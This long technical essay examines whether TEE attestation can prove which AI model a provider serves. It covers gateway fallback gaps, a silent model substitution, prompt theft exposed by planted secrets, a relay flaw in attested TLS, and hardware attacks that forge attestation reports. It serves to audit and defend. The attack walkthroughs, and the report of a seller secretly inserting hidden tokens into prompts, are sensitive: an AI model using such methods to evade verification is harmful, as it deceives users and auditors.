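Checks on the weights protect people only if their requests reach the machine that performs the checks. Many services put a gateway in front of their models, which can send some requests to attested machines and others elsewhere. The operator may have an ordinary reason for sending requests elsewhere, such as keeping the service running when the attested machines fail. Every attestation the service publishes can still be valid when an unattested machine answers a request, because none of them covers that machine.

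Two cases from 2026 show different versions of this gap. In May, NEAR AI's service answered a request for one model with a different model. In November, Phala, another company that sells private access to open models, disclosed a breach in which prompts were stolen from a server running in a developer mode. The published accounts of that breach mention no changed answers.

### What a gateway's attestation proves

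Suppose a client sends a request to a gateway, *G*, which passes it to a model machine, *M*. An attestation from *G* identifies the gateway's software. It tells the client which model *M* runs only if three further conditions hold:

1. *G*'s software demands an attestation from *M* before passing on the request.
2. It compares *M*'s measurement with the reference value for the requested model.
3. *G*'s own measurement covers the list of reference values, so the operator can't edit the list unnoticed.

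A gateway can easily check that *M* is a genuine TEE without checking which model it runs. Any model can run in a TEE, so such a gateway will accept a machine with the wrong model. When a request crosses several gateways, each one has to check the next in the same way. If one doesn't, attestation no longer covers any machine behind it.

### A request for DeepSeek, answered by Qwen

*Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry on Miller's website, tests the attestations of several providers every day. It records that on 5 May 2026 a client requested DeepSeek-V3.1 from NEAR AI and got Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a smaller model from another developer. The client, part of an AI agent program called hermes-agent, detected the switch because the model's name did not match the one requested.

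The registry describes the substitution as silent, but it gives no cause and does not record whether NEAR AI had announced a replacement. NEAR AI may have retired DeepSeek-V3.1 and documented Qwen as its replacement. When the registry's test program requested two other models on 13 May, NEAR AI's service replied that each name was neither a valid model name nor an alias. The service therefore seems to have supported aliases, which make one name point to another model. NEAR AI could have made DeepSeek-V3.1 an alias for Qwen when it stopped offering DeepSeek. A routing mistake would have looked the same to the client.

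An announcement would have helped people who read it, but software that requests a model by name would still have been given the replacement. Refusing the request with an error, as the service did twice on 13 May, is a better way to retire a model. The error message could name a successor so that the customer decides whether to switch.

NEAR AI had already fixed part of its gateway by the time of the substitution. The gateway previously found its model machines through an address that the operator could rewrite, so the operator could redirect traffic without changing the gateway's measurement. In March and April 2026, NEAR AI removed that address. It also made the gateway check each model machine's processor report, runtime measurement and GPUs before sending it requests.

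However, NEAR AI had not filled in the gateway's list of approved configurations, so the gateway accepted any Intel TEE with up-to-date firmware. A machine running Qwen instead of DeepSeek would also pass this check, so the gateway's attestation could not rule out the substitution.

The client made up for this by pinning several values for each model, which means it stored its own list of approved values in advance and rejected anything else.

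| What the client pinned or compared | What a mismatch would reveal |
|---|---|
| Identifier of the application | The request went to a different deployment |
| Hashes of the approved configurations | Someone changed the containers or their settings |
| Hash of the operating system image | The machine runs a different system, such as a development version |
| Public key of the service that gives the machine its secrets | The machine got its keys from an unapproved source |
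| File, version and hash of the model's own start-up configuration | Someone changed how that model starts |
| Name of the model, compared with the name requested | Another model is answering |

Comparing names caught the substitution, although it is the weakest check in the table. It worked because the service reported the model it was using, but a dishonest operator could make the service report whatever name the client expected. The check against pinned configurations is harder to pass, since a machine set up for Qwen should have a different configuration hash from one set up for DeepSeek. But if a configuration names a model without fixing the hash of its weights, an operator could still put different weights under the same name.

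### Which links were missing in May 2026

The registry combines automatic tests with written reviews. The reviews cover matters that a program can't easily judge, such as back doors and how a provider announces changes. They grade each service as Stage 0 or Stage 1, where Stage 1 is better. On 13 May 2026, the registry showed these results:

| Service | Missing link | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| NEAR AI, with the hermes-agent client | The gateway accepted any up-to-date Intel TEE; the client's pinned values closed the gap | 1 |
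| Phala's own machines | A development operating system let the operator log in | 0 |
| Chutes, reached through Phala's RedPill gateway | The attestation included neither a hash of the configuration nor a verdict on the GPUs | 0 |
| Tinfoil | None in the written review, but the automatic tests verified nothing that day | 1 |
| Venice | Depends on which company runs the model; attestations were sometimes unavailable | 0 to 1 |

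Venice received a separate Stage 0 rating for its published instructions for AI agents, which included none of the standard checks. An agent that followed them would encrypt its requests without verifying whose machine held the key.

The detailed results show that it can be hard for a customer to know who runs a model. RedPill listed six models under Phala's name, but only two ran on Phala's machines. RedPill relayed requests for two others to NEAR AI and for the last two to Chutes. Venice's GLM-5 also ran at NEAR AI. An auditor who examined only the company named on the bill would have missed most of these machines.

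Of the 22 entries that the registry tested, only Venice's GLM-5 passed every automatic check required for its type of service. It failed the check on the machine behind the gateway, but the registry apparently did not require that check for Venice. The other six models running at NEAR AI also failed it. NEAR AI's gateway had been checking those machines since the spring, so the failures presumably mean that the registry could not confirm the gateway's result from outside.

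The passes also deserve some caution because the registry reuses Phala software that reads certain signed verdicts from Intel and NVIDIA without verifying the signatures.

### Two million prompts with planted secrets

A registry can test only the machines that providers show it. Dragos, an industrial security company, tested where prompts actually went. Its chief research officer published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026).

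From July to November 2026, the team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a web link and working login keys for an empty cloud account. Each link and set of keys appeared in only one prompt, so anyone who used them revealed which prompt they had read and which provider had received it.

Attackers had broken into three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that in the largest breach, the thief took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, and tested some of the keys within hours. The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, so the thief must have been copying traffic where it first arrived, not on the machines that ran the models.

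Encrypting prompts all the way to an attested model machine would have made such copies useless. Providers had instead relied on Zero Data Retention, a promise not to routinely store prompts or answers, and some of the stolen requests carried that label. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the providers were handling real customers' requests alongside the test prompts, so the attackers almost certainly copied the customers' requests too.

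Dragos also found leaks that involved no break-in:

| Finding | Type of failure | Relevance to model substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers on a marketplace for AI services recorded their customers' prompts | Privacy | A seller that receives readable prompts can also choose which model answers |
| A router secretly forwarded some requests to that marketplace | Privacy | Customers could not know which machine or model would answer |
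| US companies reselling a Chinese lab's models sent prompts back to the lab | Privacy | The machine that answered was not necessarily the reseller's |
| One seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt | Change to the served system | The model received instructions or text that the user had not written |

The hidden tokens matter most for an audit because they change the served system even if the weights are the audited ones. If the seller added them before the prompt reached the model machine, an attestation from that machine would not reveal them. If the client had encrypted the prompt to the model machine, the seller could not have inserted anything.

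The team traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems that it could not identify. The router has since told Dragos that it stopped forwarding requests. Dragos did not name the Chinese lab, whose systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, later acknowledged that its security monitoring had extracted links from forwarded requests and visited some of them, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). MiniMax has turned this off on the forwarding paths it has confirmed.

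Planted secrets are good evidence when somebody uses them. If nobody does, that proves much less, because a thief can keep a copy without ever using it. Planted secrets also do not show which model produced an answer, but they can help model audits by revealing an undeclared path, which auditors can then test with ordinary questions.

### OpenRouter's response

OpenRouter forwards customers' requests to many providers, including some that Dragos tested. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (22 November 2026) announced that the company had removed three providers and withdrawn the Zero Data Retention label from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model). Some of these withdrawals were precautionary. OpenRouter notified customers who might be affected and stated that the research showed no breach of its own systems.

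The company is adapting Dragos's test to run continuously. It is also checking network paths to find providers that forward requests to third parties. Both measures should expose some undeclared machines, but neither would show which model ran on them. The announcement does not include an attestation requirement.

OpenRouter had not named the removed providers by 1 December, but Miller says they were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. TEE providers handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's roughly 25 trillion daily tokens, so one TEE provider among the three removed is more than their share of traffic would suggest. Three removals are too few, though, to show that TEE providers are less secure than others.

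### Phala's server in a bypass mode

Phala sells only TEE-based access to models, so a thief should not have been able to read its customers' prompts. Miller reports that the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, which lets developers skip protections while they test software. The attacker also had to break into a system outside the TEE, and got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, according to Phala's detailed incident report, which Miller cites. Miller thinks the TEE should have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly.

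A server handling customers' requests should never run without its protections, but that requirement failed here. The result was theft, but an operator could also leave one machine in bypass mode, load an unaudited model on it and send it selected requests. Attestations from the company's other machines would remain valid.

Phala had received warnings. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had reported that its production traffic was passing through software left in a development bypass mode. In May, the registry found a related problem on Phala's model machines, which ran a development version of their operating system. That version included a remote login service, and a start-up script gave the operator access to it. The production version has no such service. Phala could have switched to that version without changing the rest of its configuration, but had not done so by 13 May. Miller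 does not say whether the server breached in November ran the same development version.

The measurement covered the start-up script, so the attestation in May accurately described software that gave the operator access. Anyone with that access could have read prompts or changed the model after start-up, and a client that accepted the development image's measurement would not have detected either. This differs from the break-in at NEAR AI, where an outside attacker exploited a flaw in the approved software.

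### Attesting every hop and rejecting development software

The fix for a gateway is to separately check the gateway and the machine that runs the model. *Teep* (2026), a program that runs on the user's computer between an app and the provider, does this for NEAR AI. Its April 2026 version makes up to 29 checks on a provider and 13 more on NEAR AI's gateway. It can also skip the gateway and connect directly to the machine that runs the requested model, which leaves one fewer component to trust.

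A gateway can safely stay in the path if it handles only encrypted messages, but the encryption has to protect answers as well as requests. Miller describes a privacy flaw at Venice, whose server could replace the key used to encrypt answers. An insider who replaced the key could read an answer, and could also replace its text before passing it on unless the client had another way to confirm where it came from.

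A client needs two checks to reject development software. The first uses a flag in Intel's attestations that shows whether the hardware is in debugging mode. *Teep* requires this flag to be off for both the gateway and the model machine. The flag would probably not have exposed Phala's development image, because a machine can load an operating system with developers' tools while its hardware is in normal mode. The client therefore also needs to check the operating system's measurement against an approved list that contains only production versions.

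These checks have to control whether the client sends the request. *Teep* blocks a request if any enforced check fails, but its documentation describes some failures as known limitations of current providers, and those block a request only if the user chooses to enforce them. One of its 29 checks is whether the attestation identifies the model's weights by hash. Anyone who wants the audited model has to enforce that check. Otherwise the client can enforce every hardware check and still accept the wrong model.

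### Alarms for unattested traffic

Blocking protects users whose clients check attestation, and alarms can protect other users by alerting auditors and the provider that some requests have taken an unapproved path.

An earlier incident at Phala shows why outside alarms are useful. On 31 May 2026, an attacker began changing customers' virtual machines on Phala's cloud, and later pushed an altered start-up script to many of them. Phala learned of the attack when a customer reported something odd, more than 16 hours after the first confirmed change. The company fixed the flaw within an hour of the report. If the machines' measurements covered the script, as they did on the model machines in the registry, a program comparing each machine's measurements with their reference value could have raised the alarm as soon as an altered machine restarted.

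Receipts would also let an auditor check for diverted requests across all traffic. If a gateway accepts 1,000,000 requests in a day and attested machines sign receipts for 999,000 answers, then 1,000 requests either failed or took another path. The auditor can ask the operator to account for them. The gateway must run measured software too, because an operator that controls the request count could leave out the diverted requests.

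Without receipts, outside testers would struggle to find a path that carries so little traffic. Fallback tends to happen in bursts, when the main machines are overloaded, so a test at a quiet hour could miss it.

### What failing closed costs

Operators build fallback paths because checks fail for harmless reasons. On the day of the registry's results, seven of the 22 entries returned errors. Three were for models or attestations that the service could not find, two were connection failures, and two were requests that timed out after a minute. A client can't tell a broken server from an operator that is hiding something, so one that fails closed would have refused all seven and left its users without answers from those models.

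Updates cause outages as well, because clients reject new software until they have its reference value. With hermes-agent, someone must first review NEAR AI's new configuration hash and add it to the client's list. The delay gives reviewers a chance to look at the software before people rely on it, but it also applies to urgent security fixes. Providers can reduce the problem by publishing new hashes before they deploy the software and keeping the old version running for a few days if it is safe.

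The checks themselves are usually quick. *Teep* adds 200 to 500 milliseconds to the first request, then reuses the result for ten minutes and adds less than a millisecond to each later request. In the registry's tests, however, attestations for the two Chutes models took 37 and 66 seconds to arrive, while other providers that returned valid reports took two to six seconds. A chat user would probably not wait a minute for a first answer, so a slow attestation service creates pressure to skip the check.

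Spare attested machines are a better fallback. If one group of machines is available 99% of the time, a service that relies on it and fails closed would be down for about seven hours in a 30-day month. With a second group that is equally reliable and fails independently, both would be down at once for only about four minutes. The spare machines must run the same audited model and pass the same checks. *Teep* already supports switching between several machines at Chutes, though in May the registry could not confirm their configuration.

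In practice, failures are not fully independent, because a faulty update or an outage at a chip maker's verification service could stop both groups. Running different versions of the serving software would help with faulty updates, but auditors would have to approve both versions. The operator also has to pay for GPUs that often sit idle, which could cost a small provider much more than the attestation checks.

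Falling back to an unattested machine is cheaper, but an operator can abuse it as it could a "continue anyway" button, by making the attested path fail for the request it wants to divert. A service can still offer an unattested path to people who would rather have an unverified answer than none, but it should have a separate name that the client must request, so that a fault can never move someone there automatically.

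## Answers from another machine: the relay flaw in attested connections

A client that refuses every unattested path can still send its requests to the wrong machine. When it connects, it checks a report from a TEE and sets up an encrypted connection. If the report isn't tied to that connection, the report can come from one machine while the connection ends at another. The client's check passes because the report is genuine and the measurement matches, but a machine that nobody has checked answers the user.

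This is called a relay because one machine passes on another's report. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), which Meta cites for its connection design, warned that an endpoint could claim properties belonging to a third system that the attacker also controls. An operator that wants to substitute a model has this control because it owns both machines.

### Old reports in WhatsApp's first design

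In the simplest version of the flaw, an attacker reuses an old attestation report. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's TEEs produced reports with no timestamp and no random value from the client (finding TOB-WAPI-7). The reports therefore lacked freshness, meaning evidence that the hardware produced them for the current connection. Someone who broke into a TEE once could have kept its report and connection keys, then posed as that TEE indefinitely from a server anywhere.

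The finding concerned privacy, since the false server would have received users' messages. It could also have answered them with any model.

Meta now uses the random value from the client's first message as a nonce in each report, so the client rejects old ones. Sardar (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, argues that this does not make the evidence fresh, because Meta uses the connection's random value instead of a separate one for attestation. This claim seems too strong for saved reports, since the client picks a new value for each connection.

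A fresh report can still come from the wrong machine. Trail of Bits also recommended deriving the value in the report from the record of the connection's setup messages, which would tie the report more closely to one connection.

### Two connections with two secrets

These systems use TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. In simplified form, a TLS connection starts like this:

1. The client chooses a secret number *x* and sends *g*ˣ, where *g* is a public value, along with a random value.
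2. The server chooses a secret number *y* and sends *g*ʸ. Both sides can now compute the shared secret *g*ˣʸ, but an eavesdropper cannot.
3. The server sends a certificate containing its public key, and signs the messages so far with the matching private key. In the designs discussed here, the certificate also contains the attestation report.
4. Both sides confirm that they saw the same messages, and the client sends its data.

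In a toy key exchange with *g* = 5 and arithmetic modulo 23, a client whose secret number is 6 sends 8, a server whose secret number is 15 sends 19, and both compute the shared secret 2. If a third machine, whose secret number is 3, sits between them and holds a separate connection with each, its shared secret is 6 with the client and 5 with the server. These secrets differ, but the client's random value can be the same in both connections because anyone can copy it. A report that contains only the random value therefore matches both connections.

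### Seven bindings and what the proof tool found

Every report has a small field that the software in the TEE fills in and the hardware signs without interpreting. Designers use it to bind the report to a connection. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) tested seven values that the field could hold when attestation happens during connection set-up. They used ProVerif, a program that treats encryption as unbreakable without the key and searches for any sequence of messages that violates a stated property.

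The property was that the client and the TEE must be at opposite ends of the same connection. That is, for every report *e*, if the client accepts *e* on a connection with secret *x*, and the TEE issues *e* on a connection with secret *y*, then *x* = *y*.

TLS derives several secrets in turn, so Sardar and colleagues tested the property at three levels. Level 1 uses the shared secret *g*ˣʸ. Level 2 uses a key that also depends on both sides' complete opening messages. Level 3 uses the key that encrypts the client's actual data. That key depends on everything up to the server's last set-up message. A binding that reaches one level also reaches those below it, but only a binding at level 3 covers the key that protects a user's prompt.

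Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, list the systems that use each binding, and an August version of the same document gives the levels:

| Value in the report | Used by | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Client's random value from TLS | Meta, according to the August version | None |
| Separate random value for attestation | No system named | None |
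| Early exporter, a value computed from the client's opening message | No system named | 1 |
| Server's public key | No system named | None |
| Attestation value and early exporter | No system named | 1 |
| Attestation value and public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, an industry test project and, according to the September version, Meta | None |
| Attestation value, public key and early exporter | A 2024 draft standard | 1 |

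All seven bindings were vulnerable to relay attacks. Sardar and colleagues propose an eighth, which changes the message containing the server's signature. This binding reaches level 2, and they think level 3 may be impossible during set-up without further assumptions.

The result is based on a model of TLS 1.3 in which only the server proves its identity and the two sides share no key from an earlier connection. The attack does not require weak hash functions or a weak key exchange. If only the client's random value binds the attestation report to the connection, the attacker needs no secret. If the report also contains the server's public key, the attacker needs the matching private key, which is supposed to stay inside the TEE.

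The proof therefore shows that the designs with a public key depend entirely on keeping one private key secret, and that attestation adds no further protection if that key leaks. It does not show that outsiders can impersonate all these services today.

### What CVE-2026-33697 covers

*CVE-2026-33697*, an entry in the National Vulnerability Database of publicly known security flaws, covers only versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a system for running AI on confidential machines. Sardar and colleagues apply the same finding to Meta and others because their designs are similar.

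According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), an attacker can pose as the attested service only after extracting the temporary private key for a TLS connection, through physical access or by exploiting weaknesses in the processor. The entry gives a severity of 7.5 out of 10 and classes the attack as highly complex and requiring local access. An operator already has local access, though it is an obstacle for outsiders.

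No patch existed when the entry appeared in March 2026. The entry recommends keeping firmware up to date, checking every available field of the report and, where possible, requiring both sides to present certificates from a recognised authority. According to the entry, these steps reduce the risk but do not remove it.

### How developers and standards writers responded

In *TLS and TEEs* (Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina), Cocos AI's developers accept the finding. They maintain that their protocol is secure if the private key never leaves the TEE, but agree that a system should not depend on that one assumption. They planned to adopt the level 2 binding first and then explore attestation after set-up.

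Other projects reacted over the summer of 2026. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, had adopted a test implementation of attestation during set-up. The implementation's developers declared it vulnerable on 17 July and archived it on 22 July. The draft standard it was based on was withdrawn by its writers on 23 July. Edgeless Systems published a security advisory on 29 July. Privasys, which makes similar software, published its own in early September and moved two of its packages to attestation after set-up.

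Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable in September. The October 2026 update of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) does not change that, because nothing in the attestation report it describes comes from a secret that the client and the TEE share. The report contains a hash of the public key and a hash of a bundle that includes the client's random value. This is stronger than using the random value alone, because a relay attack now requires the private key.

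Meta's list of threats includes an attacker who extracts a certificate's private key and tricks clients into connecting to ordinary hardware. Its stated defence is the random value, which would not stop an attacker who held the key for the current connection.

Not everyone agrees that attestation during set-up must be removed. A rival draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force keeps it and adds later checks. A new version of that draft came out on 5 August, after the earlier draft was withdrawn. Sardar and colleagues object that the draft's binding still lacks a shared secret and that the later checks make attestation during set-up unnecessary. Their own document is an individual submission, so it does not settle the question for the standards group.

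*TEE Anchor* (2026) takes a milder view, calling designs robust if they bind the server's certificate and weak if they bind only a random value. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the research breaks one way of connecting a report to a network session, not the hardware or attestation itself. That distinction is fair, although Anjuna sells confidential-computing software and says its own design already has the fix.

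Much of this disagreement is about whether the private key will stay secret. A customer worried about outside hackers may reasonably assume that it will. That assumption is harder to accept when the suspect is the operator, who chooses the hardware, installs the software and can work on the machine for as long as it likes.

### Tying the report to the finished connection

The repair that Sardar and colleagues recommend is to attest after set-up:

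1. The client and the server finish setting up the TLS connection.
2. Each computes the same value from the secret they now share. The value identifies the connection without revealing the secret.
3. The TEE puts this value into a new report, along with a random value from the client.
4. The client compares the report with the value it computed itself, and sends the user's prompt only if they match.

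In the toy example, the client would check for a value derived from 6, but the attested machine could only supply a report with a value derived from 5, so the client would close the connection. A stolen certificate key would not help the machine in the middle, because the two secrets would still differ.

The evidence for this repair is less complete than the evidence against the seven bindings, and weaker than a proof covering a finished product. *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) lists no known attacks on attestation after set-up, and Sardar and colleagues say they believe this approach can reach level 3.

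The repair also depends on two conditions. First, Miladinovic and colleagues point out that data can start to flow before attestation is complete, so the client has to hold back the prompt until the check succeeds. Second, the measured software must compute the connection value itself. If it accepted a value from outside, an operator could supply one from a different connection, and the hardware would still sign the report containing it. An auditor therefore has to confirm from the source code that the software cannot accept an outside value.

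Attesting after set-up also lets the client ask for a new report later on the same connection. Services that rehash the weights at intervals could return each new hash this way.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes a different repair that needs no changes to the application. The report contains a hash of *g*ʸ, the number that the server sends in step 2 of the set-up. The client hashes the number it received and compares the two, so a report made for another connection does not match. This binding was not among the seven that Sardar and colleagues tested. A relay would need *y* or the keys derived from it, which should exist only briefly, rather than the certificate's private key. The system must also attest only to numbers produced inside the TEE.

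### Checking whose machine it is

Even a perfect binding proves only that the connection ends at the machine in the report, which may not be the machine the client meant to reach. In a diversion, an attacker redirects the client to another TEE that runs the approved software, perhaps in a building where the attacker can tamper with the chip. A client that checks only software would accept this TEE.

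*TEE Anchor* addresses this by having an organisation vouch for its own machines. That helps a customer who trusts the organisation and fears an outsider, but not when the organisation itself is the suspect, because it can vouch for both the attested machine and a compromised one.

An outside party therefore needs to approve the individual chips, or at least be able to see the list of approved chips. Meta publishes the identities of its authorised host machines in the same outside log that records its software. Meta still decides which machines to include, but an auditor could compare the list with the machines in Meta's data centres. Participants in the standards group have also asked how a client would learn which chip identities are legitimate.

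This check and the binding depend on each other. A list of approved chips does not catch a relay, because the report comes from an approved chip while the user's connection ends at another machine, which may not be on any list.

### When an operator could obtain the key

For an operator with two machines, the difficulty of substituting a model through a relay depends on the binding:

| What ties the report to the connection | What a relay requires |
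|---|---|
| Nothing | One old report and its private key |
| Client's random value | No secret |
| Random value and a public key used for many connections | The private key, once |
| Random value and a new public key for each connection | The private key for that connection, while set-up is under way |
| Value derived from the finished connection's secret | The connection's own secrets, or measured software that signs values supplied from outside |

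In the third row, freshness does not help once the key has leaked, because the attested machine keeps issuing new reports for the same key. Meta and Cocos AI both create a new key for each connection, so one stolen key does not compromise later connections. An operator would have to extract keys repeatedly and quickly.

The operator might not have to break the hardware to get the private key. Sardar and colleagues mention systems that deliver the key to a running TEE from outside. If the operator runs the service that delivers the key, it may already have a copy. To prevent this, the measured software should create the key itself and contain no function for exporting it.

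A key can also be predictable. The report authenticates the public key but does not show how the software generated it. Sardar and colleagues cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success. They do not claim that the flaw broke any particular attested connection. Copying or rolling back a machine's random-number state could cause a similar problem. Clients can reject firmware with known flaws, and auditors can require software that draws on several sources of randomness.

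Flaws in the approved software can also expose the connection keys. An attacker who can run code inside the TEE, as happened at NEAR AI, may be able to read them. An operator with a developer login like the one on Phala's machines may be able to as well. Hardware flaws can also expose the keys.

In all these cases, the operator only has to read a key, not alter the weights or software in the attested machine, so rehashing the weights every 30 seconds would find nothing wrong. A leak that looks like a privacy problem can therefore let the operator serve a different model.

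Receipts provide a second defence if the TEE signs them with a different key from the one that secures the connection. An operator that had only the connection key could send the user another model's answer, but could not sign a receipt for it. It could obtain a real receipt by forwarding the prompt to the attested machine, but that receipt would contain the hash of the attested machine's answer, which would not match the answer the user received. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the hardware attests to each answer, so a stolen connection key would also not be enough to pass off another model's answer as the attested model's.

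The same weakness can exist behind the machine that the client checks. In WhatsApp's system, Meta uses the same kind of attested connection between the first TEE and the machines that run the models. An operator with a model machine's private key could relay that machine's report to the first TEE and answer from a different model. A fix on the phone would not prevent this, because the phone would still be connected to the correct TEE. Meta would also have to bind the report to the finished connection between its servers.

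## Forged hardware reports

These repairs all work only if the hardware's report is true. An operator that can get a genuine chip's signature on a false measurement can run any model and report the audited one.

Since December 2024, academic researchers have shown in laboratories that it is possible to forge hardware reports on server processors from Intel and AMD. They wrote mostly about private data, but a forged report also directly allows model substitution, because an unapproved machine can pass as the approved one and answer the user itself.

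### Which checks a forged report defeats

An operator that holds a chip's signing key doesn't need a TEE. It can run an unaudited model on an ordinary server and sign that server's reports itself. Almost every check described so far then passes:

| Check | Result when the operator holds a signing key |
|---|---|
| Signature and certificates | Pass, because the key belongs to a genuine chip |
| Nonce | Passes, because the operator can sign a new report for each connection |
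| Reference value and transparency log | Pass, because the false report contains the approved measurement |
| Binding to the finished connection | Passes, because the unapproved server really is at the other end |
| Repeated hashing of the weights | Passes, because the unapproved software can return the audited hash every time |
| Receipts | Pass, because the false report vouches for the key that signs them |
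| Tests of the model's answers | Can still fail, because they do not use the report |

An operator without the key may still be able to make the chip record and sign a false measurement. The unaudited model has to run on that chip, but the client receives an equally valid report. Some attacks can also alter a correctly attested virtual machine after it starts, for example by turning on debugging functions that give the operator access to its memory. The operator could then replace the weights without changing the report.

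A stolen key does more damage than a single false measurement because it works on any machine. An operator could use one key to sign reports for thousands of ordinary servers.

### What researchers have shown

The findings concern Intel's SGX, which protects a single program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect a whole virtual machine and so suit large models better.

Two of the attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, extracted Intel signing keys by observing encrypted data as it passed between the processor and memory. WireTap broke SGX's attestation on older servers (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*). According to The Hacker News (2025), the key came from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted.

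In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the attack to current servers. They took a key from an Intel machine with up-to-date firmware and used it to sign reports for software running without protection. They also presented an attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as their own. Using both techniques, they ran a front end for a language model outside any TEE while it passed NVIDIA's attestation check. They did not swap the model, but the attestation would not have prevented them from doing so.

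A false processor report makes the GPU's report worthless too, because software on the processor side connects the GPU's report to a particular machine.

The BadRAM and DDRop attacks produced false measurements. BadRAM, which a European team published in December 2024, gave AMD's processors false information about their memory. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) made memory keep old data when the processor tried to replace it. The tested processors accepted the old data because they can detect whether data in memory is encrypted but not whether it is current.

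On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues gave their own virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate one, and Intel's software issued a valid report for it. An optional TDX mode with stronger memory protection prevents an attacker from tampering with other people's virtual machines, but the attacker can still disguise their own, which is all an operator needs to do to substitute a model.

The Fabricked and Mior attacks need no physical access. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) assumed an attacker who controls the server's start-up firmware and its hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. An operator with its own servers normally controls both. Their attack misdirected data while AMD's security processor was setting up SEV-SNP, which left SEV-SNP's protections incomplete. They could then forge reports and turn on debugging in a running virtual machine.

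*Mior* (2026) exploits a separate flaw to interfere with the same stage of start-up and achieves the same results. The debugging attack worked in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

*SKYFALL* describes an attack that recovers parts of a protected virtual machine's state from traces left in an AMD processor's cache. The attack only reads data, and in one test it recovered a disk-encryption key. This is a privacy failure, but reading data can also be enough to let an operator serve a different model if the data includes the right key. WireTap and TEE.fail also only read data, but they obtained a signing key. A leaked connection key would allow a relay.

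| Finding | Products affected | Physical access | Effect on reports | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (December 2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | Usually, and only briefly | Forged | AMD released firmware that checks the memory at start-up |
| WireTap (October 2025) | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon servers | Yes | Forged with a stolen key | Intel considers it out of scope |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX on later Xeon servers; AMD SEV-SNP | Yes | Forged on Intel; data read on AMD | Both consider it out of scope |
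| Fabricked (April 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | No | Forged | AMD released fixes, starting in November 2025 |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel TDX and SGX; AMD SEV-SNP | Yes, briefly | Forged on TDX | Both companies' general policies exclude physical attacks |
| Mior (November 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP; tested on one Zen 5 chip, with Zen 3 and Zen 4 possibly affected | No | Forged | AMD lists firmware from August and plans a further update in December |
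| Skyfall (November 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | No | Data read only | AMD lists a processor update from August and planned a further one for November |

More of the software-only attacks target AMD than Intel, but this is weak evidence that Intel's chips are safer. Schlüter and colleagues chose to study AMD partly because it publishes more of its design. They also tried to study Intel's equivalent protections but gave up because the mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. Their failed attempt is a good example of the difficulty of auditing hardware, which Gloria Z considers the biggest obstacle to using TEEs in AI governance.

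The flaws in AMD's chips also seem to be related. *RMPocalypse*, a 2025 attack, had already forged reports by corrupting the same protective table that Fabricked and Mior leave incomplete. *BREAKFAST* (2026) describes another attack on the connections inside AMD's chips and argues that they have a systemic class of weakness. It proposes broader design changes, with individual fixes as a stopgap. AMD's fix for Fabricked does not address Mior, which supports the argument that the weakness is systemic.

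### What chip makers promise

Intel and AMD both promise protection from a hostile hypervisor. AMD also treats the server's start-up firmware as untrusted, so Fabricked and Mior broke one of its guarantees, and AMD issued or scheduled fixes.

Intel restates in *TEE.fail* (2025) that it considers physical attacks out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for not planning any mitigation.

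AMD sometimes releases fixes for physical attacks anyway, as it did after BadRAM. In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* described another physical attack, which could have let an attacker run their own code on the security processor. AMD called it out of scope but provided fixes as an extra layer of defence. Customers can't count on AMD doing this every time.

Some physical attacks also can't be fixed with an update. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's earlier SGX design used stronger encryption but protected at most 512 megabytes of memory. To protect a terabyte, Intel adopted encryption that always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text. Intel told the researchers that it could not change this on existing processors. Large models need the extra memory, so returning to the older design is impractical for them.

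Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a hospital that rents machines from a large cloud company. The company locks its buildings and offers TEEs mainly to reassure customers about software and staff with remote access. But Chuang and colleagues point out that many services now use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator at all, even though the chip makers rely on the operator for physical security.

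This problem is worse when checking which model a company serves, because the company may own the building, employ the technicians and keep the machines for years. De Meulemeester and colleagues say their attack needs only one brief visit to the hardware, and the rest is done in software. They list dishonest insiders, tampering during delivery and government orders as ways to get that access. An operator with its own data centre needs none of these, because it can open its servers during ordinary maintenance.

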